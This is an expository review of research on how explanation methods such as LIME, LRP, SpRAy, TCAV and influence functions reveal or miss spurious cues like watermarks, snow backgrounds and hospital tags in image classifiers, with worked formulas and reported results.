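In *Why Should I Trust You?*, the paper that introduced LIME, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) tested whether explanations help people recognise a bad classifier. They deliberately trained a bad one on 20 photographs of wolves and huskies, chosen so that all the wolves had snow behind them and none of the huskies did. The classifier was a logistic regression, a simple linear model, that used features from an early layer of Inception, a convolutional network Google had already trained. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light area at the bottom and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour or pose.

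The 27 participants were graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They saw ten photographs with the classifier's answers. Eight answers were correct, and the two errors were on a wolf without snow and a husky on snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work in the real world and how they thought it distinguished the animals. They then saw the same photographs with LIME explanations and answered again. Three independent evaluators judged whether each student had mentioned snow or the background.

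| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

Almost half of the students had thought of snow before they saw any explanation, probably because the two errors were a strong hint, but they had also speculated about other patterns. After seeing the explanations, nearly all of them identified the right cue. Some of the change may be due to seeing the photographs again, since no comparison group saw them twice without explanations. The students also judged only a bad classifier, so the study can't show whether the explanations would have lowered their trust in a good one. Ribeiro and colleagues knew about the snow cue from how they had chosen the training photographs, and the 60 further photographs confirmed it.

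Ribeiro and colleagues had also chosen which ten photographs the students would see. A developer with thousands of images must choose without knowing where the errors are or what they have in common. For text, Ribeiro and colleagues devised a procedure to pick a few examples whose explanations together cover the most important words. They left the equivalent for images to future work, because a segment of one photograph has no obvious counterpart in another.

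### Grouping maps by position

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) proposed sorting the maps by computer. Its method, Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), divides the maps for one class into groups, so a person needs to look at only a few from each.

SpRAy first computes an LRP map for every image and shrinks the maps to the same small grid, which was 20 by 20 in their main experiments. It then links each map to the few that resemble it most. The links form a matrix *W*, in which *w*ᵢⱼ is 1 if either map is among the other's nearest neighbours and 0 if not. From this, SpRAy computes the graph Laplacian,

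*L* = *D* − *W*

where *D* is a diagonal matrix that holds the number of links of each map. The number of eigenvalues of *L* that equal zero is the number of groups with no links between them. For example, if there are four maps and the only links are between maps 1 and 2 and between maps 3 and 4, the eigenvalues are 0, 0, 2 and 2, so there are two groups. Real groups are rarely so separate. If a weak link of strength 0.1 also joins maps 2 and 3, the eigenvalues become 0, 0.095, 2 and 2.1. There is still a large jump after the second eigenvalue, and SpRAy uses such jumps, called eigengaps, to detect groups. A person then has to work out what the maps in each group have in common.

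Lapuschkin and colleagues applied this to two classifiers for PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs with 20 object classes. One was a deep convolutional network, trained first on ImageNet and then on PASCAL VOC photographs. The other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that computes hand-designed descriptions of small image patches, summarises them statistically and passes the summary to a linear classifier. The two recognised horses almost equally well, with an average precision of 81.6% for the deep network and 80.5% for the Fisher vector classifier.

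The deep network's LRP maps highlighted the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's maps were often brightest in the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs had a copyright tag from the same online picture collection. Researchers had used the benchmark for years without noticing the tag.

It was therefore the Fisher vector classifier that relied on the tag, although people often describe the case as if it involved a deep network. For instance, *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) includes it in a discussion of shortcuts in deep networks without naming the classifier.

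Two interventions confirmed that the Fisher vector classifier relied on the tag. When Lapuschkin and colleagues removed the tag from a horse photograph, the classifier no longer recognised the horse. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car on a meadow, it detected a horse. Removing the tag hardly changed the deep network's output, so the editing is unlikely to have spoiled the photograph.

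Lapuschkin and colleagues first noticed the tag by looking at individual maps. SpRAy then detected it independently by dividing the Fisher vector classifier's horse maps into four groups. One group contained horses with riders, another contained hurdles and other surroundings of equestrian sport, and two contained the tag, one in portrait photographs and the other in landscape photographs. The deep network's horse maps formed a single group, as did the photographs themselves, so the tag stood out only when the researchers grouped the images by how the classifier used them.

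They attribute the difference between the classifiers partly to the deep network having already learned from ImageNet what horse-like animals look like. But the deep network also relied on a spurious cue. It needed square images, so the researchers had extended each photograph to a square by repeating the pixels at its border. Aeroplane photographs mostly have plain blue sky there, and the network had learned to treat the resulting strips as evidence for "aeroplane". Lapuschkin and colleagues had missed this when they inspected maps for all 20 classes by eye. They found it only after SpRAy showed large eigengaps for the aeroplane maps, and confirmed it by changing the padding, which strongly affected the network's output. Inspecting the original photographs could not have revealed the cue, because the padding created it.

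Anders, Weber and colleagues (2019), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, extended SpRAy to larger datasets. They plotted the coordinates that spectral clustering computes for each map, so people could look for unusual groups in a two-dimensional picture. Two maps still count as similar if they are bright in the same places, whatever the photographs show there. Hinns and Martens (2025), in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, object that a watermark whose position varies would probably end up in several groups, and the horse tag did appear in two. Delzer and Bender also found that SpRAy struggles with complex features and with very uneven group sizes.

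### Grouping maps by what they highlight

Hinns and Martens propose Segment Attribution Tables, which group attribution values by the name of the object or part they fall on. A separate segmentation model outlines regions of each photograph and labels them "eyes", "hooves" or "watermark". If *M* is the set of pixels in a region and *A* is the attribution map, the region's value is the absolute value of its mean attribution:

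*ā* = |(1/|*M*|) Σ_(p in M) *A*_p|

Taking the absolute value after averaging gives a low score to regions with mixed positive and negative attributions. Dividing by the number of pixels favours small regions. A watermark of 100 pixels with an attribution of 0.5 each ranks above a body of 10,000 pixels with 0.05 each, although the body's total is ten times as large. The tables therefore also list the size and total attribution of each region.

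The tables for many images can be averaged in two ways, which can rank rare cues differently. Suppose a watermark appears in 10 of 100 photographs with a value of 0.5, while eyes appear in all 100 with a value of 0.1. If each region is averaged over only the photographs that contain it, the watermark ranks first. If a missing region counts as zero, the watermark's average falls to 0.05 and the eyes rank first.

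To test the method, Hinns and Martens trained convolutional networks to distinguish horses from zebras, with a watermark in a random corner of some of the zebra photographs. The tables showed that the watermark had a strong influence when at least 15% of the training zebras had one. Accuracy was a less sensitive sign, differing by only 3.6 percentage points between test images with and without the watermark even when 25% of the zebras had one. With more watermarks in training, the difference rose to 50 points, by which point the network classified every watermarked image as a zebra and every other image as a horse.

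This search was easier than looking for an unknown cue, because Hinns and Martens had given the segmentation model a list of twelve regions that included "watermark". They also computed the tables on test images that all carried the watermark, so the experiment shows that the method can detect a cue that was rare in training, but doesn't show that it can detect one that is rare among the inspected images. A segmentation model can also work without such a list, but the table will have no row for a cue that the model doesn't outline and label.

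The underlying maps can also be wrong. In *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025) avoid methods such as Grad-CAM for this reason and measure the effect of removing each part of the image. A vision transformer can process an incomplete set of patches, so they could leave a patch out instead of covering it with grey. As with occlusion, a patch's influence is the drop in the probability of the correct class when that patch is missing.

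One measure of reliance on spurious cues is the average influence of the patches outside the object's bounding box divided by the average influence of those inside. If the averages are 0.02 outside and 0.01 inside, the ratio is 2, and a ratio above 1 indicates reliance on something other than the object. In certain ImageNet classes, Kang and colleagues found many images on which several models relied strongly on such cues, including watermarks and backgrounds. The measure can miss a watermark printed across the object, because it lies inside the box. A cue that covers several patches may also have little measured influence, because the remaining patches can make up for the one removed. An ordinary convolutional network needs the complete grid of pixels, so the nearest equivalent to removing a patch is to occlude it.

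### Searching the features a network has learned

In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2023) searched a network's last feature layer for directions that correspond to spurious cues. As in the class score formula, each feature *k* contributes *z*ₖ = *w*_ck *a*ₖ to the score of class *c*. Their network, a version of ResNet-50, has 2,048 such features, too many to check one by one for every class.

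They reduced the number with principal component analysis, or PCA, a standard method for finding the directions in which data vary most. They applied it to the contributions *z*ₖ for all the training images of one class. If *v*ₗ is one of these directions and *z̄* is the class average, the direction adds

αₗ(*x*) = (Σₖ *v*ₗₖ) · Σₖ *v*ₗₖ (*z*ₖ(*x*) − *z̄*ₖ)

to the class score of image *x*. Suppose there are only two features, and an image exceeds the class average by 2 on the first and 1 on the second, so its score is 3 above average. For the directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6), the contributions are 1.4 × 2 = 2.8 and 0.2 × 1 = 0.2, which add up to the same 3. Nearly all of the excess comes from the first direction.

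To find out what a direction responds to, Neuhaus and colleagues started from a plain grey image and changed its pixels to make αₗ as large as possible. This usually produces meaningless noise in an ordinary network, so they used an adversarially robust one, trained to give the same answer when someone deliberately makes small changes to the pixels. For each class, they synthesised images for the 128 directions with the greatest variation and kept the ten directions whose images the network assigned to that class with the highest probability.

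A person then looked at each synthetic image and the five training photographs with the highest αₗ, along with Grad-CAM maps for the direction. For "hummingbird", one of the synthetic images showed a bird feeder and no bird. The person marked a direction as spurious if the synthetic image mainly showed something that didn't belong to the class, all five photographs contained the same thing, and the Grad-CAM maps were bright mostly outside the class object. This took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours for all of ImageNet. After a second person checked the results, 322 spurious features in 230 classes remained.

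The test used photographs from the web that showed the suspected cue without the class. Four ImageNet classifiers identified bird feeders without birds as hummingbirds, graffiti as freight cars, eucalyptus leaves as koalas and jets of water as fireboats. They even identified bees on a feeder as hummingbirds, although "bee" is an ImageNet class. Only 15% of the hummingbird training images show a feeder, and another 15% show part of one. The photographs became Spurious ImageNet, a dataset for measuring how much any ImageNet classifier depends on such cues.

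The web photographs show that the cue can be enough for the classification without the class object, which the Grad-CAM maps could not show. They don't show how often this happens, because they are not a random sample of bird feeders. Neuhaus and colleagues searched for them using the same directions αₗ. They also removed the positive contributions of the spurious directions from the class score, which reduced the network's dependence on the cues with almost no effect on ordinary test accuracy.

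Sparse autoencoders can also find such directions. They are small additional networks that learn to reconstruct a layer's values as a sum of a few patterns from a large dictionary. PCA directions must be at right angles to each other, so there can't be more of them than features. A dictionary has no such limit and can give separate entries to cues that PCA would mix. Researchers first used sparse autoencoders widely on language models and have since applied them to vision networks. Someone still has to look at the images that activate a pattern to guess what it represents, and the guess needs the same kind of test as the bird feeder. Hinns and Martens also warn that concept-based explanations can be fragile, citing work on sparse autoencoders by Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025).

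### Testing the suspicion in pretrained networks

Developers often start from a network that someone else has trained on a large, general collection of images, and train only a small classifier on its output. A spurious cue in the pretrained network can then affect every classifier built on it. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) investigated this problem in networks trained without class labels in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*. A journal version, *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models*, appeared in 2025. The researchers tested what the maps suggested more thoroughly in some cases than in others.

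One of them concerns detecting COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Hinns and Martens note that DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) had already documented shortcut learning in this task. Kauffmann and colleagues combined two sources to imitate the shortage of data early in the pandemic. The US National Institutes of Health supplied 2,597 X-rays taken between 1992 and 2015, before the disease existed. A public GitHub collection drawn from many sources supplied 342 X-rays with COVID-19 and 193 without. The researchers trained a linear classifier on the output of PubMedCLIP, a network pretrained on medical images and their captions.

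Its accuracy, averaged over the two classes, was 88.6%. It classified all the test images from the National Institutes of Health correctly, but its accuracy on the GitHub images was 75.2%, and it wrongly detected COVID-19 in 10 of the 25 GitHub X-rays without it. This is a false positive rate of 40%, but with so few images, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 23% to 59%. Even a rate of 23% would be a serious problem for a diagnostic tool.

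To explain the errors, Kauffmann and colleagues examined which X-rays PubMedCLIP treats as similar. The network turns each image into a list of features Φₖ, and the similarity of two images is the sum of the products of their features. A variant of LRP called BiLRP divides this similarity among pairs of regions, one from each image:

BiLRP(*x*, *x*′) = Σₖ LRP(Φₖ(*x*)) ⊗ LRP(Φₖ(*x*′))

The symbol ⊗ means multiplying every value in the first map by every value in the second. Suppose a feature equals 2 in one X-ray, all due to printed text, and 4 in another, with 3 due to text and 1 to the lung. The product is 8. BiLRP assigns 6 to the pair of text regions and 2 to the pair formed by the text in the first image and the lung in the second.

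For pairs of X-rays with COVID-19, the similarity came mainly from shared text-like annotations. LRP maps of the complete classifier showed that it also used annotations, typically in the upper right corner, as evidence against COVID-19. Kauffmann and colleagues concluded that the classifier misclassified many of the GitHub X-rays without COVID-19 because their annotations differed from those on the National Institutes of Health images.

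The maps suggested the cue without any information about where the images came from, but only the comparison of the two sources showed that the classifier made far more errors on one of them. The cue is plausibly linked to those errors, but this is less certain because the sources differ in more than their annotations, and the results don't include accuracy on the same X-rays with the annotations erased. The comparison also doesn't test the classifier on outside data, since part of the training set came from the same GitHub collection.

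Kauffmann and colleagues compared four versions of ResNet-50 on ordinary photographs. One, CLIP, learned to match images with their captions. Two others, SimCLR and Barlow Twins, learned to produce similar features for differently cropped and coloured versions of the same photograph. The fourth learned from class labels in the usual way. On top of each, they trained one classifier for eight kinds of truck and another for 16 kinds of fish.

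The BiLRP maps showed that CLIP's similarity scores for images of garbage trucks depended on a text logo in the lower left corner, while SimCLR and Barlow Twins relied on the truck. For fish, all three networks relied on people in the photograph, such as anglers holding up their catch, whereas the network trained with labels relied on the fish. The table shows accuracy in per cent on the original test images and under the changed conditions.

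| Network | Trucks | Trucks with added logo | Fish | Fish with people | Fish without people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0 | 80.5 | 86.5 | 83.8 | 82.5 |
| SimCLR | 74.8 | 74.5 | 82.2 | 78.6 | 78.4 |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2 | 80.2 | 83.1 | 75.6 | 81.1 |
| Trained with labels | 83.8 | 83.2 | 86.2 | 84.2 | 81.9 |

The truck experiment is an intervention, because the researchers added a similar logo to every test image and changed nothing else. CLIP's accuracy fell by 4.5 percentage points and the other networks' by at most 0.6, so the logo hadn't made the trucks harder to recognise. More than half of CLIP's errors were now "garbage truck", compared with less than 15% for the others. Kauffmann and colleagues then removed the feature maps that responded most to text from an early layer of CLIP. With five of them removed, CLIP's accuracy was 85.2% on the original images and 85.0% with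 the logo. Removing 20 lowered both figures to 81.2%, presumably because some of them were also useful for recognising trucks.

The evidence about fish is weaker. The researchers selected photographs with people in them and reweighted the classes so that a person's presence no longer predicted the kind of fish, but didn't remove anyone from a photograph. Barlow Twins did much worse on these images than on those without people, while SimCLR did about equally badly on both. SimCLR's performance could still be due to reliance on people, since photographs without them lack the cue, but the network trained with labels also lost 4.3 points on the photographs without people. The kind of error is better evidence. When SimCLR and Barlow Twins misidentified a fish in the photographs with people, over 70% of their wrong answers were one of the six fish that most often appear with people, compared with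 55.4% for the network trained with labels.

Some cues have no particular location, so an ordinary attribution map can't identify them. Kauffmann and colleagues found one in a program that detects manufacturing defects by comparing each image, pixel by pixel, with images of intact products. The maps mostly highlighted the real defects, along with some irrelevant background. When the researchers divided the attributions by level of detail instead of by position, they saw that the attributions to the background came from very fine patterns across the image.

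They tested this by changing how the software shrank the photographs. The new procedure smoothed the images, which improved their quality but removed the fine patterns, and the share of defects the program missed rose from 4% to 26%. The F1 score of PatchCore, a more advanced detector that uses features from a pretrained convolutional network, also fell, from 0.92 to 0.85. This score combines the share of defects found with the share of alarms that are correct. Blurring the input to remove the fine patterns from the start raised PatchCore's score to 0.97 with the old procedure and 0.96 with the new one.

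## Experiments with planted cues

Discovering the horse tag and the bird feeder doesn't show how many other cues researchers missed. Measuring that requires knowing the right answer in advance, so researchers plant a cue in the training images, confirm that the network relies on it, and check whether an explanation reveals it. The harder test is whether the explanation would also have helped someone who didn't know the cue was there.

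### A background that fills the picture

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) made training images with every bird in front of a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest, then trained a small convolutional network to tell birds from dogs. On pictures with no animal, the network still answered "bird" for sky and "dog" for bamboo 97% of the time, so it had learned to use the background.

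They then compared the maps from 15 attribution methods with two reference maps. The first gives all the relevance to the background and none to the animal. The second weights that background by the attribution map of the same scene without the animal. They measured agreement with the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares the brightness, contrast and structure of two images in small windows and equals 1 if the images are identical.

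The methods scored from 0.78 to 0.98 against the second reference, and Adebayo and colleagues concluded that the maps identify the spurious background. However, this reference itself depends on an attribution map, so a high score may only mean that the map of the background changes little when an animal is added. Even guided backpropagation, whose maps barely depend on the weights in a network's higher layers, scored 0.82.

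Thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70 against the first reference, but SmoothGrad Squared and VarGrad scored only 0.06 and 0.08. These two scored highest against the second reference. They square the smoothed gradients or take their variance, which probably leaves a few very bright pixels that look nothing like an evenly filled background. They may still be useful for finding the cue. *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (2023) built a network with a known spurious cue based on this experiment, and judged SG-IG-SQ the most promising method for helping users identify the problem.

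Adebayo and colleagues also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. The participants saw photographs of dogs with the network's predictions and attribution maps, and rated whether they would recommend the network on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). For a normal network, the median ratings were 4 with gradient maps, 4 with SmoothGrad and 3 with Integrated Gradients. For a network that relied on the background, the medians were 2, 2 and 3. Most participants said the maps for this network did not highlight what they expected, yet some still recommended it.

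They rejected a network trained on wrong labels more firmly, with medians of 1, 2 and 1, but mainly because they could see that its predictions were wrong. When a network relies on a spurious cue, its predictions don't reveal the problem as long as the cue still matches the class. The maps were also little help with wrong labels. When Adebayo and colleagues flipped 10% of the training labels, the maps for the mislabelled images had similarities of 0.73 to 0.99 with those from a network trained on the correct labels.

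### A tag, a stripe and a blur

In 2022, the question changed from whether a map can show a cue to whether it can alert someone who doesn't suspect one. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) imagine an engineer who receives a finished network for detecting knee arthritis and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital tag. This is realistic, since Delzer and Bender describe a pneumonia-detection network that relied on markers specific to each hospital.

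The experiments used hand X-rays from five age groups, knee X-rays with five grades of arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. The researchers planted one of three cues in the images of a single class: a hospital tag reading "MGH", a pair of vertical stripes, or a blurred background. In the hand X-rays, for example, they added the tag to the pre-puberty class. They called the blur "non-visible" because people do not easily notice it.

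To check that a network had learned the cue, they computed a spurious score for the class *j* that went with it:

SC = P(network predicts *j* after the cue is added | it did not predict *j* before)

Suppose a network assigns 160 X-rays to age groups other than "pre-puberty", and pasting in the tag changes 144 of those answers to "pre-puberty". The spurious score is 144/160 = 0.9. The researchers called a network spurious if its score was above 0.85 for one of the cues, and normal if it was below 0.1 for all three cues and every class. These limits exclude networks that combine the tag with real evidence about the bones, so the results apply only to networks that rely on a cue almost completely or hardly at all.

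Another intervention reverses the link between cue and class. *Discriminative Feature Attributions* (2023) did this with patches of noise planted in chest X-rays. Moving the patches to the pneumonia class reduced the network's accuracy from 100% to 0%, which confirmed that it relied only on the patches.

Adebayo and colleagues then used SSIM to compare maps from spurious and normal networks. The ideal map in the table marks only the tag. A high value is good for the known-cue measure but bad for the others, where it means that the maps fail to distinguish a spurious network from a normal one or that a normal network appears to use the tag. The values are averages for the tag on hand X-rays.

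| Measure | Maps compared | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known cue | Spurious network's map of a tagged image, and the ideal map | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Unknown cue | Both networks' maps of an untagged image | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| False alarm | Both networks' maps of a tagged image | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
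| False alarm, ideal map | Normal network's map of a tagged image, and the ideal map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

Adebayo and colleagues adopt a scale on which similarity is weak from 0.2 to 0.4, moderate from 0.5 to 0.7, and high above 0.75. By that standard, all four methods found the tag at least moderately well. They advise anyone who already suspects a visible cue to compute maps for images that contain it and for the class associated with it. A map for "post-puberty" could easily miss a tag that the network uses as evidence for "pre-puberty".

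The methods did much worse with the blur, scoring between 0.13 and 0.21 on the known-cue measure for hand X-rays. Even someone who suspected the blur would have learned little from these maps.

False alarms were a problem even with the tag. Normal networks hardly responded to it, yet their maps resembled the ideal map for a spurious network. For the gradient, the similarity to the ideal map was 0.65 for a spurious network and 0.56 for a normal one. On the dog photographs, the normal network scored higher, at 0.76 compared with 0.71. A bright tag on a gradient map was therefore poor evidence that the network relied on the tag. Part of the reason for the high scores of normal networks may be that the ideal map is blank except for a small tag, so any mostly dark map looks somewhat like it.

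*Are We Merely Justifying Results ex Post Facto?* (2025) adds a bright pixel to the top left corner of all test images of one class, as a planted cue that might distort an explanation. A procedure called RBP reduced the paper's measure of this distortion for every explanation method and dataset tested.

### Why the unknown-cue result is ambiguous

The unknown-cue measure is high when the spurious and normal networks produce similar maps of an ordinary image, in which case a developer would see nothing unusual. But for three of the four methods, the values for hand X-rays were 0.35 to 0.39, which is weak similarity on the paper's own scale, so the two networks' maps looked quite different. Adebayo and colleagues still concluded that the methods do not indicate an unknown tag. Only guided backpropagation, with a value of 0.75, clearly fits that conclusion.

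They also point out that the false-alarm values are typically higher than the unknown-cue values, and infer that the methods are more likely to raise a false alarm than to reveal a defect. But a low unknown-cue value should count in a method's favour, so the comparison supports their concern about false alarms but not the claim that the maps give no warning.

Their conclusion may still be right for a reason the measure leaves out. The engineer in their example has only one network, so she can't tell whether its map differs from a normal network's. If she had a normal network for the same task, she could use that one instead.

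The maps may also differ for reasons other than the tag, since two normal networks trained from different random starting weights can produce different maps. The measure compares only spurious networks with normal ones, so it can't separate the effect of the tag from ordinary variation in training. If two normal networks also had a similarity of around 0.37, the low values would not be evidence that the tag had an effect.

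SSIM adds to the uncertainty. In the 2020 experiments, Adebayo and colleagues computed gradient maps of pictures of clothing with two networks, one trained on clothing and the other on handwritten digits. The SSIM between the maps was 0.70, but the correlation between their pixel rankings was only 0.001. The maps looked alike even though the networks were sensitive to different pixels. A person glancing at a map probably notices the general pattern more than the ranking, so SSIM may be a poor measure of what the map contains even if it reflects what people see fairly well.

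### Concepts and influential training images

The 2022 experiments included two other ways to explain a network. One was TCAV, short for testing with concept activation vectors, which measures how strongly a class depends on a concept that the user chooses, such as "wrist" or "hospital tag". The user collects images that show the concept and others that don't, and records the values *h* that each image produces in one of the network's layers. A linear classifier learns to separate the two sets, and its weights form the concept vector *v*. For an image *x* and class *k*, the sensitivity to the concept is

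*S*(*x*) = ∇ₕ*s*ₖ(*x*) · *v*

which is the rate at which the class score changes when the layer's values move in the direction of the concept. If the gradient is (0.5, −0.2) and the concept vector is (0.8, 0.6), the sensitivity is 0.40 − 0.12 = 0.28, so more of the concept would raise the score. The TCAV score is usually the share of a class's images for which the sensitivity is positive.

For the hand X-rays, a radiologist marked six regions used to judge bone age, and Adebayo and colleagues treated each region as a concept. They trained the linear classifier 100 times per concept to guard against chance results. When they added the tag or stripe as a concept, TCAV revealed that the spurious network depended on it, but TCAV didn't reveal the blur. When they tested only the six regions, the scores of spurious and normal networks didn't differ significantly, so the results gave no sign that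 a concept was missing. TCAV also raised fewer false alarms than the attribution maps.

A method called ACE proposes concepts automatically, so the user doesn't have to. It divides images into segments and treats groups of similar segments as concepts. When Adebayo and colleagues tried this kind of segmentation, it isolated the tag in only 25% of the images they examined and was ineffective for the stripe and blur.

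The other approach, training-point ranking, looks for the training images that most affected the network's answer for a test image. Influence functions estimate how the loss on a test image would change if a training image had slightly more weight:

*I*(*x*_test, *x*ᵢ) = −∇ℓ(*x*_test)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇ℓ(*x*ᵢ)

Here ∇ℓ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's weights, and *H* is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. In a network with one weight, if the two gradients are 0.4 and 0.6 and *H* is 2, the influence is −0.12. The training image is then a helpful example, because giving it more weight would lower the loss on the test image. Since such estimates can be inaccurate for deep networks, Adebayo and colleagues computed them on linear models trained to imitate each network. The linear models' outputs had a correlation of 0.87 with those of the networks.

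For a test image with the planted cue, more of the top-ranked training images contained the cue when the network had learned to rely on it. A user who noticed a tag in all of them might realise what was wrong. But the tagged images all belonged to the same class, so the share of top-ranked images from the correct class also rose. A high share is a standard sign of a good explanation, but here it rose because the network had learned the wrong rule. Adebayo and colleagues warn that this could give "illusory confidence". They also argue that the user has to know about the cue to choose a test image that contains it.

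### Telling users about the cue

In the second part of the 2022 study, 200 people rated dog-breed classifiers on the same five-point scale. About half had trained a machine-learning model, and 52 had no familiarity with the field. The researchers told one randomly chosen group about possible spurious cues but not the other. Participants saw SmoothGrad maps, TCAV scores, influential training images or, in the control condition, only the predictions. The table shows the median ratings, with asterisks for results that Adebayo and colleagues marked as statistically significant.

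| Explanation | Normal network, not told | Normal network, told | Spurious network, not told | Spurious network, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4* | 4* | 3* | 3 |
| TCAV | 4* | 3 | 3* | 2* |
| Influential training images | 3* | 3 | 3* | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Among the people who knew nothing about the cues, no explanation led to a rating below 3 for the spurious network. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that none of the methods was effective for this group, because the participants did not conclusively reject the network. But the explanations did have some effect, since the median rating without them was 4 for both networks. SmoothGrad and TCAV correctly made people more doubtful of the spurious network, lowering its rating to 3 while the normal network's stayed at 4. Influential training images lowered both ratings to 3, which suggests that they made people more cautious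 in general.

The warning alone didn't help either. People who knew about possible cues but saw only predictions gave the normal network a 3 and the spurious network a 4. Only TCAV users who had been warned rejected the spurious network, with a median of 2. SmoothGrad users still gave it an undecided 3 after the warning, even though the map comparisons suggest that the method can highlight a known tag.

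### Information that people can't see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* that explanations contain more information about unknown cues than the earlier measures suggest. They first tested those measures on artificial maps and found that the measures hardly distinguished ideal maps from pure noise. On the known-cue measure, ideal maps scored 1.000 and noise maps scored 0.965. On the unknown-cue measure, ideal maps scored 0.991 and noise maps scored 0.996.

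These values also conflict with the earlier paper's scale for interpreting SSIM, which put the similarity of two random images below 0.00023. This is presumably because the teams scaled the maps differently before comparing them. If so, a value of 0.37 in one experiment can't be judged by a limit set in another.

Cardozo and colleagues replaced SSIM with a second classifier, which predicts from an explanation alone whether it came from a spurious or a normal network. For each planted cue, they trained 100 networks of each kind. They trained the second classifier on explanations from 70 spurious and 70 normal networks and tested it on the other 30 of each. Its accuracy is the Explainer Divergence Score. Random guessing gives 50%, so a score well above that means the explanations contain some information about the cue. The ideal maps scored 82.3% and the noise scored 51.2%.

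This also solves the problem of variation between training runs. The second classifier is trained on many networks of each kind with different starting weights, and can classify new networks accurately only if the two groups differ consistently.

The planted cues were a square in the corner, a vertical stripe and noise over the whole image. The network had to recognise shapes in dSprites, a set of simple flat figures, or in 3dshapes, a set of computer-rendered scenes. The table shows the second classifier's accuracy in per cent. The second row covers only images without the cue, from classes not linked to it.

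| Explanation | dSprites: square | dSprites: stripe | dSprites: noise | 3dshapes: square | 3dshapes: stripe | 3dshapes: noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 79.9 | 83.1 | 71.7 | 100 | 99.6 | 98.7 |
| Integrated Gradients, unrelated images | 59.0 | 68.9 | 61.0 | 100 | 99.7 | 98.4 |
| Influential training images | 88.7 | 88.1 | 79.5 | 67.5 | 86.7 | 70.3 |
| Extracted concepts | 71.5 | 70.7 | 74.4 | 59.5 | 72.0 | 56.9 |

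The second row has the most surprising result. On 3dshapes, Integrated Gradients maps of unrelated images were enough to identify nearly every spurious network, although Cardozo and colleagues saw nothing in those maps that would let a person do the same. They suggest that a planted cue can change how a network processes images of different classes.

The experiment does not solve the engineer's problem, however, because someone has to plant the cue in 70 networks before training the second classifier. The cue is unknown only in that nobody points it out in the test network. Since each classifier learned about a single cue, the results don't show that a classifier trained on stripes would recognise a hospital tag. The spurious and normal networks had also learned from different images, so their maps may differ in ways that have little to do with reliance on the cue.

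### When the cue isn't in the picture

Bacha and George (2025) demonstrate a more basic limit in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*. They fine-tuned a ResNet-18 to tell sheep from cows and added a red square to the bottom right corner of the training images with sheep. The test images had no red squares, so the network, which had learned to rely on them, frequently classified sheep as cows. A Grad-CAM map for one of these errors mostly highlighted the sheep.

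A small formula illustrates why. Let *r* be the redness of the corner, from 0 to 1, and *w* the evidence from the animal, and suppose that the "sheep" score is

*s* = 3 · ReLU(*r* − 0.5) + *w*

The corner adds 1.5 to the score when the square is present (*r* = 1) and nothing when it is absent (*r* = 0). When it is absent, the gradient with respect to *r* is also 0 because the ReLU is inactive, and covering the corner with something that isn't red makes no difference, so all the attribution goes to the animal. The map correctly describes what produced the remaining score, but it doesn't show that the missing 1.5 caused the error.

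Some networks behave differently. If the formula had 3*r* in place of the ReLU term, the gradient at the corner would be 3 even without the square. The map would highlight an ordinary patch of grass, and the viewer would have to guess which cue the network responds to there.

Bacha and George look for the cue in the training images instead. They first measure the influence of a training image by the similarity of two loss gradients, taken with respect to the network's weights θ:

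*S* = cos(∇_θ *L*_test, ∇_θ *L*_train)

If the gradients are (3, 4) and (4, 3), the similarity is 24/25 = 0.96. A training step that lowers the loss on one image would then also lower it on the other. The second step computes the derivative of *S* with respect to each pixel of the training image. The resulting attribution map shows how a small change in each pixel would affect the training image's influence on the test image.

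For the misclassified sheep, the most influential training images showed sheep with red squares, and the maps highlighted the squares. When Bacha and George increased the share of training images with the square, accuracy on sheep fell and the square's importance in the maps rose.

They also tested the method on CIFAR-10 photographs by keeping only some pixels of an influential training image and giving the network one more training step on it. Keeping the 20% of pixels that the map ranked highest lowered the loss on the test image by 0.078 on average, while keeping a random 20% raised it by 0.083. The advantage was no longer clear when they kept 70% of the pixels, as expected, because most of the image then remains in both cases.

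Unlike the engineer with the tagged X-rays, a developer using this method doesn't need a test image that contains the cue. Bacha and George started from an error, and the red squares in the training images were easy to see. But the error occurred only because the test images lacked the square. With test images from the same biased collection, there might have been no error.

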